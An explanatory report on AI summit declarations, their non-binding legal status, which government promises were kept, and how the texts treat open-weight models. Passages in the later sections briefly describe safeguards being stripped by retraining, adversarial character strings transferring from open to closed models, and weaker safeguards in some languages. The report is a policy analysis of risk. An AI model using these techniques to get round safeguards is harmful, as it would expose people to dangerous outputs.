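The Charter is a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources, such as computing power, datasets and open models, and for supporting innovation that meets local needs. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations have endorsed it, little more than a quarter of the number that endorsed the Declaration. Some accounts confuse the two groups. Harvard's Ash Center says the Declaration's signatories endorsed the Charter, and *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes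 it as "committing nations" to expand access. Most of the Declaration's signatories only took note of the Charter. India does not appear to have announced a fund or permanent staff for it, and without money it is hard to see how the Charter would supply chips to countries that cannot afford them.

The Global AI Impact Commons is more concrete. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, who heads India's AI programme, described it as "a repository of use cases", The Decoder reported. The name is misleading because it suggests a shared pool of computing power or data.

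Each entry describes an AI project that has already worked somewhere, using a standard format that covers the results, the partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry is about Adalat AI, which operates in Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, the tool needs modest resources, and courts are now trying it in several African countries that share India's common-law tradition. A justice ministry in one of those countries could learn from the entry roughly what it would have to spend and whom to ask.

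Carnegie India helped to build this repository, so the doubts that Singh and colleagues raise about it carry some weight. They wrote in April 2026 that it still needed a permanent institution to run it, stable funding, and people to check new entries and update old ones. They also want it to include failures, which would improve it because a ministry cannot learn from successes alone how often similar projects fail.

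The Trusted AI Commons is meant to gather tools, benchmarks and good practice for checking whether AI systems are reliable. It was unfinished when governments recognised its "development". At the summit the OECD, the Indian organisers, Mozilla, Mistral, the British AI Security Institute and ROOST, which promotes open-source safety tools, invited developers to submit testing tools by the end of March 2026. The best would go into the OECD's existing catalogue and help shape the commons. This is a sensible way to start, since many good testing tools are proprietary or too difficult for non-specialists to use. But the catalogue belongs to the OECD and would exist without the summit. By early December 2026 there was little public sign of a separate commons with its own operator and budget.

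### Two pledges from the companies

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Indian government announced the pledges on 19 February, and Vaishnaw called them a "significant outcome" of the summit, according to Kumar (2026).

Under the first pledge, companies will publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This could be valuable because the companies hold evidence that labour ministries cannot collect. A ministry can survey accountants about whether they use a chatbot, but the developer can see which tasks they give it. However, each company chooses what to release. Anthropic had already announced that India was the second-largest market for its Claude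 chatbot, which is useful to investors but of little use to a labour ministry.

The second pledge is about testing AI systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Global Government Forum reported that companies and governments are to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise together, with "flexibility" over tools and methods. The companies presented this as a matter of inclusion, but it also affects safety. Joint tests by government institutes in 2025 had already shown that safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in others, so a company that tests mostly in English may not know how its model will respond to a request in Telugu for help with a crime.

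Neither pledge has a deadline comparable to the one companies accepted in Seoul, and neither requires a company to hold back a model that performs badly. There appears to be no joint report of results so far. *Building Momentum*, a post from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, promises to track what became of the commitments from all four summits before the next summit, in Geneva. The post wrongly credits the Declaration with an emphasis on transparency and usage data, which governments did not write about and which come from the companies' pledge.

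### The case for a thin text

Critics thought the official outcome had little to do with what people had discussed in New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Supporters of the themes India had chosen in place of safety were also disappointed, because the text did not bind governments on those either. In Tech Policy Press, long-standing contributors to open digital resources welcomed the goals but found no concrete commitments to open-source AI.

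The declaration's defenders care more about who endorsed it than what it says. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) calls it "a great sign" that the United States, China, the EU, India, Britain and Russia all endorsed the text, some of them during wars and disputes with one another. The Asia Group says a non-binding text makes it easier for a wide range of countries to help shape norms. Most of these countries have no frontier developer and had no say at Bletchley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants binding agreements, was relieved that the companies had made "any commitments at all" and hoped these would begin a process.

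This argument has some merit. A summit boycotted by both the United States and China could do little about frontier AI, and after Paris such a boycott seemed possible. But both countries had endorsed the much franker Bletchley Declaration, as had 24 others on the New Delhi list. To add Russia and dozens of smaller countries, and to win back the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris, India gave up nearly everything those 26 countries had once been willing to say about danger.

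Whether the trade was worth making depends on what governments do with the wider membership. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland use the Geneva summit to explore a shared scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models for countries unable to test them. This would help developing countries, and it fits both India's agenda and Britain's original one. But it would need a budget and probably the cooperation of the United States, which said in New Delhi that it wanted no global body of that kind.

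## How far the statements bind governments

None of the summit statements or GPAI declarations is a treaty, so a government that fails to keep a promise in one, such as the Seoul promise on risk thresholds, does not break international law. Some of the earlier texts contain firmer promises than the New Delhi Declaration, which would be hard to break even if it were law.

### The test for a treaty

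The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. In practice, this depends on whether the parties meant to take on legal duties or only to make a political promise. Judges look for that intention in the agreement's wording and in the circumstances in which governments agreed to it.

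A document's title does not determine whether it binds governments. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting were a treaty because the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed a list of commitments. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make a binding agreement, but the judges relied on what he had signed. A "declaration" or "statement of intent" on AI could therefore have bound governments if they had worded it to do so.

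Treaties usually use "shall" for a duty and end with clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has such clauses, and could not take effect until five states had ratified it. In the summit texts, governments included no such clauses and used other verbs, such as "resolve", "plan" and "take note". New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration eleven months late simply by adding its name. The closing lines of the New Delhi text, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, contain the phrase "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", but this describes the projects around the Declaration, not the Declaration itself.

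### How the EU classifies the texts

The EU's internal papers show most clearly what a signatory thought it was agreeing to. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that the European Commission could not sign even a non-binding agreement with another country without approval from the Council, where the member governments sit. The Council therefore has a procedure for "non-binding instruments" (NBIs), which it has used for both GPAI and summit texts.

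The Council of the European Union approved GPAI's Belgrade declaration in a written vote that opened on 18 December 2024, two weeks after the ministers had met, and closed the next day. Its vote on the Paris Statement, headed "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument), opened on 5 February 2025 and closed the following evening after two extensions. Every delegation voted in favour of both texts.

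Italy attached a reservation to its Paris vote. It wanted to decide later whether to join the platform for public-interest AI because "there are not enough details about it available to date", according to the Council of the European Union. Unlike a treaty reservation, which can change a country's legal duties, this one had no legal effect because the Statement did not require Italy to join. Still, it suggests that officials read these texts closely and worry about what others may later expect of their governments.

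A year later, the Council sent delegations the New Delhi text as the second step of the same procedure (Council of the European Union, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026). The EU's label does not prove what Washington or Beijing intended, but no signatory appears to have claimed that any of these texts legally binds it.

A government that ignores one of these statements cannot be taken to court for it and owes no compensation. It can also change course without giving notice, so a new administration can drop its predecessor's promise immediately.

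### What became of the promises

The table lists the main promises governments made. It includes the British chair's statement on testing, because several governments acted on it, but leaves out the companies' pledges.

| Text | What governments said they would do | Verb | Date | Named body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Support shared research on frontier safety | "Resolve" | None | None in the text; Britain then commissioned the scientific report | Kept |
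| Bletchley Declaration | Meet again | "Look forward to" | 2024 | South Korea, as host | Kept |
| Bletchley Declaration | Build national policies based on risk | "Will focus on" | None | None | Too vague to check |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Invest in public testing | "Plan" | None | National institutes | Mostly kept |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | Develop a network of testing institutes | "Shared ambition" | None | The institutes | Kept |
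| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Develop proposals on risk thresholds | "Plan", "ambition" | Before the Paris summit | None | Missed |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | Launch a platform for public-interest AI | "Have launched" | Already under way | A new foundation | Kept, with few grants so far |
| Paris Statement | Have an observatory track AI's energy use | "Welcoming" | None | International Energy Agency | The agency took it on |
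| Paris Statement | Study AI and jobs through a network of observatories | "Recognize the need" | None | None | No clear result |
| Paris Statement | Start a UN scientific panel and dialogue | "Reaffirmed their commitment" | None | United Nations | Kept |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Foster a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity | "Will work to" | None | None | Too vague to check |
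| GPAI, December 2023 | Continue work on safe AI at home | "Commitment" | None | None | Too vague to check |
| GPAI, July 2024 | Form a single community of experts | "Commitment" | None | OECD secretariat | Kept |
| GPAI, December 2024 | Meet again in Bratislava | "Committing" | None | Slovakia, as host | Apparently missed |

The verbs are a good guide to how much a government meant to promise, but not to whether it delivered. Of the three promises in the table for which GPAI's ministers used "commit", they kept one and apparently broke another, and nobody can check the third. The network of institutes began as only an "ambition" but was running within six months. Deadlines didn't ensure delivery either, since governments met the one for the Seoul summit but missed the one for thresholds.

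### Promises with an owner

Each promise that governments kept had the backing of an organisation or host country with staff and a budget. Britain paid for the scientific report, national treasuries paid for the institutes, and the International Energy Agency and the UN already existed. Promises without such backing either produced nothing or were too vague for anyone to judge whether governments had kept them.

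Commitments evidently do better when a particular government or body is responsible for them, but that is not always enough. GPAI had a willing host in Bratislava, and its ministers still did not meet there. Whoever is responsible can also change their mind, which puts even the successful commitments at risk. The United States, for example, helped to found the institutes' network and later told its own institute to pause public reports.

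The money may also be a sign of political will rather than the reason a promise survived, since governments pay for what they already want. The promises they kept were comparatively easy. A government can pay scientists to write a report, or open a testing institute, without restraining a company or accepting another country's judgement about a model. Agreeing on thresholds would have required at least some of that.

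The work on thresholds lacked a mandate more than it lacked money. The OECD had enough staff to study the question, but no government had asked it to write a proposal that ministers would have to accept or reject. An organisation with a budget but no such mandate would probably have produced more studies.

### Whether wider support emptied the texts

A second explanation for the disappointing record is that the texts lost content as more governments signed. The number of countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, while references to AI safety gradually disappeared.

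Seoul does not fit the pattern of smaller groups agreeing to more specific texts. The leaders' declaration there had only eleven endorsers, yet it was mostly about general aims. The next day, a group of ministers more than twice as large endorsed the Ministerial Statement, which includes the promise on thresholds and a date for meeting it.

The number of rivals endorsing a statement, like the number of countries, does not explain well how specific it is. The United States, Britain and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi text but not the Paris one, so specific language should have been easier to agree on in Paris. The Paris statement was somewhat fuller, but it had much less about danger than the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China had both endorsed. American and British negotiators may have softened the Paris text before their governments refused it, though the public record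 does not show how much.

On 13 February 2026, six days before the date in its preamble, the Council of the European Union circulated a version of the New Delhi statement that left the number of countries blank and ended with a list of placeholders, "A", "B" and "C". The wording was already close to final, with the same seven headings, including "Secure and Trusted AI", and the same phrases about taking note of voluntary projects. Many governments must therefore have joined a text that India had largely settled, so the number that joined can't directly explain its wording. India may still have kept the text thin because it hoped many countries would join.

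The host's agenda and the politics of the day seem to explain more than the growth in membership does. Britain wanted a text about catastrophic risk, while France and India wanted to discuss other subjects. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris. These changes came at about the same time as the growth in membership, and four summits are too few to separate their effects.

Governments that want firmer language can still agree on it among themselves. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the head of the Future of Life Institute, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration at the UN in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. This position is much stronger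 than anything in the New Delhi text. But a group that forms around a demand will naturally agree on it, and a call for binding rules does not itself bind anyone. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme.

### Why a text without legal force can matter

The simplest argument for non-binding texts is speed. Britain negotiated the Bletchley Declaration in about two months. A treaty could easily have taken years, and in the United States it would normally have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

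*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that the loose format helped win governments' support because each host could shape its own summit and heads of government took a personal interest. Regular meetings then gave companies and ministers a date to work towards. The memo also credits the summits with strengthening the position of safety teams inside AI companies.

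Such statements can set the terms that people use later. Velasco and colleagues, for example, define "advanced AI" in nearly the same words that governments had used for frontier AI at Bletchley. Shared terms are a small gain, but governments need agreed meanings to compare their rules. Definitions can also spread into law, and the EU's AI Act now defines an AI system much as the OECD does.

The texts can also create institutions that last beyond the meeting, such as the network of testing institutes, and can influence later law. According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits. The code is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is enforced with fines. A promise that companies made in Seoul can therefore become part of what a regulator expects. It is harder to tell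 how much the summits added, because the EU was already writing its own rules.

The memo is a sympathetic account. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report, and two Google DeepMind employees. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. The memo also counts the companies' promise to present their safety frameworks in Paris as a success, although it dates from January 2025, before the deadline had passed.

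### When the next host starts again

Velasco and colleagues warned of the main weakness, which is that the focus of the summits could drift and future hosts might know less than the early ones about governing advanced AI. A month later, the Paris summit ended without any proposals on thresholds. A year after that, governments in New Delhi endorsed a text that named none of the earlier summits, and neither host had to explain what was left out.

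No one is responsible for asking governments whether they have kept their summit promises. The OECD's published index of how countries apply its AI Principles does not cover these promises. Companies in the Hiroshima register answer public questionnaires about their conduct, but the governments that asked for the register file no similar report on what they promised at Bletchley or Seoul. Members of parliament and journalists can question their own ministers, but they see only their own country's part.

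Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics found the New Delhi Declaration too generic to protect the public. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) asked whether the declaration would influence the UN's new dialogue on AI or end up among the "ceremonial footnotes". When the dialogue opened in Geneva that July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about forty countries and asked that AI be "firmly anchored" in human rights, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The declaration does not mention human rights. One speech is limited evidence, but Switzerland, the next summit's host, was clearly not using the declaration as its starting point.

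A political text can continue to influence governments after they sign it. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding agreement on security and human rights in Europe. They also agreed to hold follow-up meetings to review how countries were carrying it out, and dissidents in the Soviet bloc used its text against their own governments. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also works without a treaty. It examines countries and publishes lists of those that fall short, and banks then treat them with more caution. Both cases suggest that the AI summit commitments need someone to check compliance more than they need legal force.

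### A secretariat and a record of promises

Velasco and colleagues considered three ways to maintain institutional memory across the summits. The host could do nearly everything, with help from the previous and next hosts. An international organisation could run a permanent, independent secretariat. Velasco and colleagues preferred a middle option, in which a small core team stays from one summit to the next and works alongside staff whom each host appoints. They feared that a full bureaucracy would cost too much and put governments off.

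The rest of their plan is meant to sustain attention to the subject. Past, present and future hosts would work together in a "troika", and members would choose each host two years ahead. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises. Advanced AI would have its own track for 15 countries and the EU. The countries would include the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, and the leading companies might attend as observers. A second track, on the public benefits of AI, would be open to many more participants.

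This would have made it harder for France to say nothing about the thresholds, because officials would already have met to discuss them. France could still have done so, since under the plan hosts keep "final authority" over what their summits produce. A troika would also leave out earlier hosts. For Geneva it would consist of India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, none of which hosted Bletchley or Seoul, where governments made their most specific promises on safety.

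GPAI partly tests the idea, because it has had a secretariat from the start. The staff have kept reports, the experts' work and a public register going through a merger and a change of name, but they could not make ministers meet in Bratislava or write a stronger declaration.

The summits have some continuity without a formal structure. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) says Switzerland prepared its bid in close collaboration with India. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that Switzerland also expects to work with the United Arab Emirates, which learned in February 2026 that it would host in 2028. That gave the Emirates about as much notice as the Oxford memo recommended.

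Tracking the commitments has so far been a private effort. Partnership on AI has promised to follow those from all four summits, and it also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to gather advice for the Swiss hosts. An outside group can usefully publish a list of missed promises, but it can't require a minister to respond. Partnership on AI also has AI companies among its partners.

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

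According to BAKOM, the Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Switzerland's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "safe" has returned to the official language, but only as one of three adjectives. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

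In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, as its delegate for the 2027 Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political results. The government wants partnerships and joint approaches with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". Six million francs may be enough for two days in a conference centre but will not pay for much afterwards, and the government has not announced a secretariat, a review of earlier promises or a fund to keep new projects running.

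ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that Swiss groups in a consultation wanted more than another declaration. They asked for practical tools that people can still use after the summit, and thought Switzerland's advantage lay in being a trusted host rather than in its size.

Rösti, whose department leads the preparations, has been cautious about rules. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported that he favours international governance of AI if it is "minimal". According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he told a business audience in September that the most important aim was to present Switzerland as the best place to invest in AI projects, but also that one country alone could not answer many of the open questions about regulation. France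 and India also used their summits to attract investment.

*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that members of the Swiss lower house from every parliamentary group have called for the Geneva summit to centre on global AI risks. The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues went further, with a motion telling the government to use the summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on severe risks from highly capable AI. The government rejected the motion in November 2026, although it shares part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Parliament can still overrule the government, but only if both chambers vote for the motion before the summit opens on 21 June 2027.

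## What the statements say about open-weight models

Governments have not agreed at any summit on whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. They have mentioned openness only briefly, in terms so vague that both supporters and critics of open-weight models can cite them in support. The commitments that companies made in Seoul are stricter, and can be read as requiring developers to keep the weights of some models private.

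### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 Programme* for Bletchley includes open-source development in a round table on sudden leaps in capability. In its chair's summary, the government recorded a debate about whether open-source models "might pose particular risks for safety but might also promote innovation and transparency". It listed the subject for future sessions.

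The Bletchley Declaration does not mention open-weight models. The text the UK government published uses the word "open" only once, to describe how countries will contribute to international discussions. But governments gave all developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, and that includes companies that publish their models' weights.

In Seoul, governments did not return to the debate directly. The ministers recognised a role in managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available". That wording includes free downloads, which are available to the public but are not commercial products. The leaders had written "commercially and publicly available" in their two texts, which the Australian government reproduces. Read strictly, that would cover only systems that are both, but the leaders probably meant either kind. Neither phrase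 distinguishes a chatbot that anyone can use from a model that anyone can download, although the dangers differ.

| Text | Wording | What it refers to | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | – | Developers' general responsibility for safety applies |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "commercially or publicly available" | Frontier models, whether sold or free | Governments recognise a role in managing the risks |
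| Companies' Seoul pledge, May 2024 | "unreleased model weights" | Weights that a company keeps private | Companies protect them from theft |
| GPAI declaration, July 2024 | "open solutions" | Not defined | Ministers rely on them to foster trustworthy AI |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" | Models, with no definition of "open" | Signatories favour them in their own projects |
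| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | "Open-source AI applications", "where appropriate" | Applications | Governments say they can help AI spread |

The Paris wording is the closest governments have come to endorsing open models. In the English text from the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories based their actions on science, solutions and policy standards, and the phrase about open models describes the solutions. The words "in compliance with countries frameworks" make this subject to national rules, so a country that restricts the publication of weights could sign without contradiction. The signatories also listed both "open" and "safe" among the qualities they wanted AI to have, but did not say which should take priority if the two conflict.

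The New Delhi wording refers to open-source applications, which don't have to run on open-weight models. An application is a product built on a model, and a developer can publish the application's code while the model stays on a company's servers. In the version that India's Ministry of External Affairs published, the governments also mention "other accessible AI approaches" alongside open-source applications, and that phrase could include a cheap closed service.

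GPAI's ministers used the stronger word "commitment", but they committed to trustworthy AI, with "open solutions" as one means of achieving it. That term could equally mean shared software, shared data or a model's weights.

Outside the summits, the G7 (2026) tried to clear up the vocabulary. In a non-binding text from May, its digital ministers proposed four labels:

- "Weights available" AI is free to download, but its licence restricts how people may use it.
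- "Open weights" AI comes with the code needed to run it and a licence without such restrictions.
- "Open source" AI also comes with the training code and the training data, or a detailed description of any data that the developer cannot share.
- "Open source AI with open data" includes all the training data.

Under this scheme, Meta's Llama models would be only "weights available", since Bengio and colleagues describe Llama's licence conditions as restrictive. The labels would help a government specify which models a rule covers, but the ministers did not propose a rule. For safety, the lowest two tiers belong together, because a licence will not stop someone who intends to commit a crime.

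### The permissive reading

No government promised at any summit to limit the publication of model weights. From the Paris summit onwards, governments mentioned open models and applications only favourably.

The Seoul texts also contain some support for open-weight models. In their passage on innovation, the ministers wrote that they "are committed" to an environment that makes it easier for startups, universities and "even individuals" to obtain "AI-related resources", which could include model weights. They added that this must respect intellectual property, which suggests they were not asking companies to give away their models unwillingly.

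The companies' pledge also seems to leave room for publishing weights. In the copy on AGORA, signatories promise in both the preamble and paragraph III to secure "unreleased" weights. The word "unreleased" would be unnecessary if they had meant to keep all weights private. Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, were among the first signatories and are unlikely to have thought they were agreeing to stop.

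All this shows that the governments did not agree to a ban, but not that they agreed to leave publication alone. The Seoul ministers' role in managing risks extends to "publicly available" models, and the later texts do not withdraw it. A government could restrict the most dangerous releases without breaking any summit promise, and it could cite the Paris wording on national frameworks in its defence. The encouragement of open models is also very general, so a government can favour them for translation or medical research without favouring the release of one that helps people make weapons.

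### The restrictive reading

Critics of unlimited weight publication base their argument on paragraph IV, in which the companies promise not to "develop or deploy" a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. If publishing weights counts as deployment, a signatory must withhold them if the risks after publication would exceed its thresholds.

The companies did not define "deploy". Bengio and colleagues describe deployment in their glossary as putting a system into operational use and "making it available to users in real-world settings". Posting a model's weights for anyone to download would fit that description.

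The companies' promise seems to cover downloadable models, although a developer could argue that the same glossary has a separate entry for "model release" and that whoever runs a downloaded copy is the one deploying it. Otherwise, a company whose model was too dangerous to offer as a monitored service could avoid its promise by giving the model to everyone. The companies also promised to consider "foreseeable use and misuse" when they assess risks, and it is foreseeable that someone will remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

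Critics have a more serious problem with the pledge's scope. The companies wrote that their commitments all apply only to frontier models, meaning models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests. A company that publishes a model six months behind the leaders could therefore say that the pledge does not cover that model.

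The two readings are compatible because they concern different parties. Governments have not asked for any limit on publication, so the permissive reading is right about them. The restrictive reading better describes what signatory companies promised about frontier models. They owe that restraint because they pledged it, whether or not governments have asked for it.

### One model, two ways to offer it

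The same promise can allow a company to offer a model as a chatbot but not to release it for download. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company scores a new model's risk without safeguards at 14 on its own scale, and that its threshold is 10.

On a hosted service, the company can filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse dangerous questions and close the accounts of people who keep asking them. Suppose these measures cut the risk by 60%, from 14 to 5.6. If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer filter requests and answers or close accounts, and users can train the model to stop refusing. In this example, the remaining safeguards cut the risk by only 10%, to 12.6.

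| How the company offers the model | Risk without safeguards | Cut from safeguards | Remaining risk | Does the pledge allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 14 | 60% | 5.6 | Yes |
| Published weights | 14 | 10% | 12.6 | No |
| Published weights, with more durable safeguards | 14 | 30% | 9.8 | Yes |

The last row shows that the restrictive reading allows some open-weight releases. The company can publish this model only if its safeguards still cut the risk by more than 4/14, or about 29%, once the weights are public.

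The most promising way to prevent harmful retraining is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot easily add that knowledge later. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A company that wants to publish a model's weights therefore has to plan for this before training begins. The pledge requires a risk assessment before training only "as appropriate".

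The company's testers would also have to remove the model's safeguards and test what is left. If they examine only the finished model, with its refusals intact, they may record something close to 5.6 when the true figure after publication is 12.6. OpenAI tested its open-weight models this way in 2025 and reported that the altered versions stayed below its high-capability thresholds. But researchers still cannot reliably predict how well a safeguard will withstand determined attackers, so the 10% and 30% in the example would be rough guesses in practice.

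Real safety frameworks rarely contain a single score like this. Each company also chooses its own threshold, so this one could have picked 13 instead of 10, published the weights with no extra safeguards and still kept its promise.

### What governments gain from open weights

GPAI's members have discussed open-weight models in more detail in a report than in any declaration. That report, the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), is a primer for policymakers that GPAI approved in June 2025. Any member could have blocked it, so it is probably the closest thing to a shared official account of such models, though approving it did not commit any government to a policy.

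According to the primer, more than half of the foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) that cloud companies offered in the spring of 2025 were open-weight. American developers had produced the most, followed by Chinese and French developers. These figures count the models on offer, not how much people use them.

The first argument for openness is that it helps research. Outsiders who have the weights can check whether a model performs as its developer claims and look for faults the developer missed. Some studies of why a model behaves as it does require changing the weights, which researchers usually cannot do through an online service.

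Open-weight models also increase competition. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and few organisations can afford that. With published weights, a small company can adapt an existing model to draft legal documents or take medical notes. Customers can then switch to the small company if a large supplier raises its prices.

Access matters most to the governments that shaped the New Delhi Declaration. Bengio and colleagues call open weights critical to wider participation in AI development, because communities with few resources can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. A hospital or ministry can also run a model on its own machines without sending patients' or citizens' data to a foreign company.

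The OECD notes that users also need computing power, data and skilled people to achieve these gains. Many countries lack these resources. A ministry gains little from the published weights of a very large model if it doesn't have the chips to run it.

The OECD's later work gives the benefits more attention than the risks. *Benefits of AI openness*, its 2026 discussion paper for the G7, links openness to innovation and economic growth. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper leaves the risks to future research. The G7 ministers cited the paper when they described what openness could do for their economies. They acknowledged concerns about misuse and security but also left the detailed work for later, so governments would need other evidence to assess the risks.

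### What nobody can take back

The main drawback of publishing a model's weights is that the developer can no longer recall the model or monitor its use. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing the download page from a platform such as Hugging Face is still a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though not to determined ones.

Open-weight models are also difficult to repair, because a developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone install it. The OECD points out that some users skip updates because they lack the skill or money, while others want to keep a function that the new version removes.

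Publishing one model can also weaken another company's safeguards. The primer describes how researchers used open-weight models to find strings of characters that, when added to a request, made the models give harmful answers. The same strings worked on other companies' closed models. The company that publishes a model may therefore not bear all the risk.

The evidence of actual harm from open-weight models is clearest for image generators. The OECD cites research that linked the release of models such as Stable Diffusion to a significant rise in sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. It found the evidence on biological and chemical weapons inconclusive and called the danger speculative. The ministers in Seoul named those weapons as a severe risk but did not mention abusive images.

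The usual advice to wait for evidence is worse for open-weight models than elsewhere, because proof of danger that arrives after the weights are published comes too late to change the decision. That is a good reason to demand more testing before publication, as Bengio and colleagues recommend, but it does not justify keeping weak models private. Supporters of openness can also fairly say that governments should not restrict a useful practice because of a speculative danger.

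### Marginal risk

Both the OECD and the scientific report discuss judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This test could settle many cases. If a new open-weight model gives a would-be attacker nothing beyond what a search engine or an older model provides, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

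The test prevents overreaction, because officials who look at a model in isolation may blame it for information that has been in libraries for decades. Comparing the model with the alternatives shows whether a restriction would make anyone safer. The OECD suggests applying the same reasoning to benefits and to other ways of achieving them. For instance, a developer might let customers adapt a model through its own service, where it can inspect the data they use. Or it could release the model to progressively larger groups and stop if early users find a serious problem.

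The test causes a problem when many developers apply it in turn. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the open-weight models already available pose a combined risk of 6, and that a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 1. If five companies, one after another, each publish a model that adds exactly 1, every release passes and the total rises to 11. Officials who would have refused a single jump from 6 to 11 have allowed it in five steps, because each new model became part of the baseline for the next.

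The OECD calls this a "boiling frog" effect, and Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk add up. The OECD concludes that marginal risk should be only one part of a broader assessment that can change as models improve. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle which models a new release should be compared with. Comparing every release with the models of a fixed year would show how much risk has accumulated. It would also stop a company from publishing a model barely different from four others already in circulation, even though withholding it would protect almost nobody.

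In the earlier example, the choice of baseline can reverse the result. The company had to withhold its weights because the remaining risk of 12.6 exceeded its threshold of 10. If a rival had already published a nearly identical model, the company could argue that its own release would add almost no risk.

The Seoul pledge does not clearly rule out this argument. The companies promised to set thresholds for risks "posed by a model or system", which suggests the model's whole risk rather than only the risk it adds. But they also allowed themselves to consider "other relevant risk factors", which could include a rival's release. The ministers used the same phrase in their list of criteria the next day. A limit on the combined risk would rule the argument out, but someone would have to track that risk across companies and countries, and neither the ministers nor the companies assigned anyone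 to do this.

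## What restrains open-weight releases in practice

Several of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge publish model weights, including Mistral, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Z.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, did not sign. If the pledge restrains anyone, signatories should take visibly more care than non-signatories before they publish a model. Some signatories do, but little of that care results from the summit texts.

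### Mistral's three weeks

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, its biggest model, on 6 October 2026. At first people could use it only through Mistral's own service, and Mistral promised to release the weights at the end of the month. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* that the company planned roughly three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral had released the weights by 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

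This order makes sense for an open-weight developer, which can still keep the weights private if a tester finds something alarming. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and the model's score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested the preview on the first day therefore tested a weaker model than the one the public received.

When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it reported that the model had refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate the company had measured in an open model. That figure applies to the model as released and does not indicate how it will behave once someone has trained it to stop refusing. Such retraining is the main danger of publishing weights.

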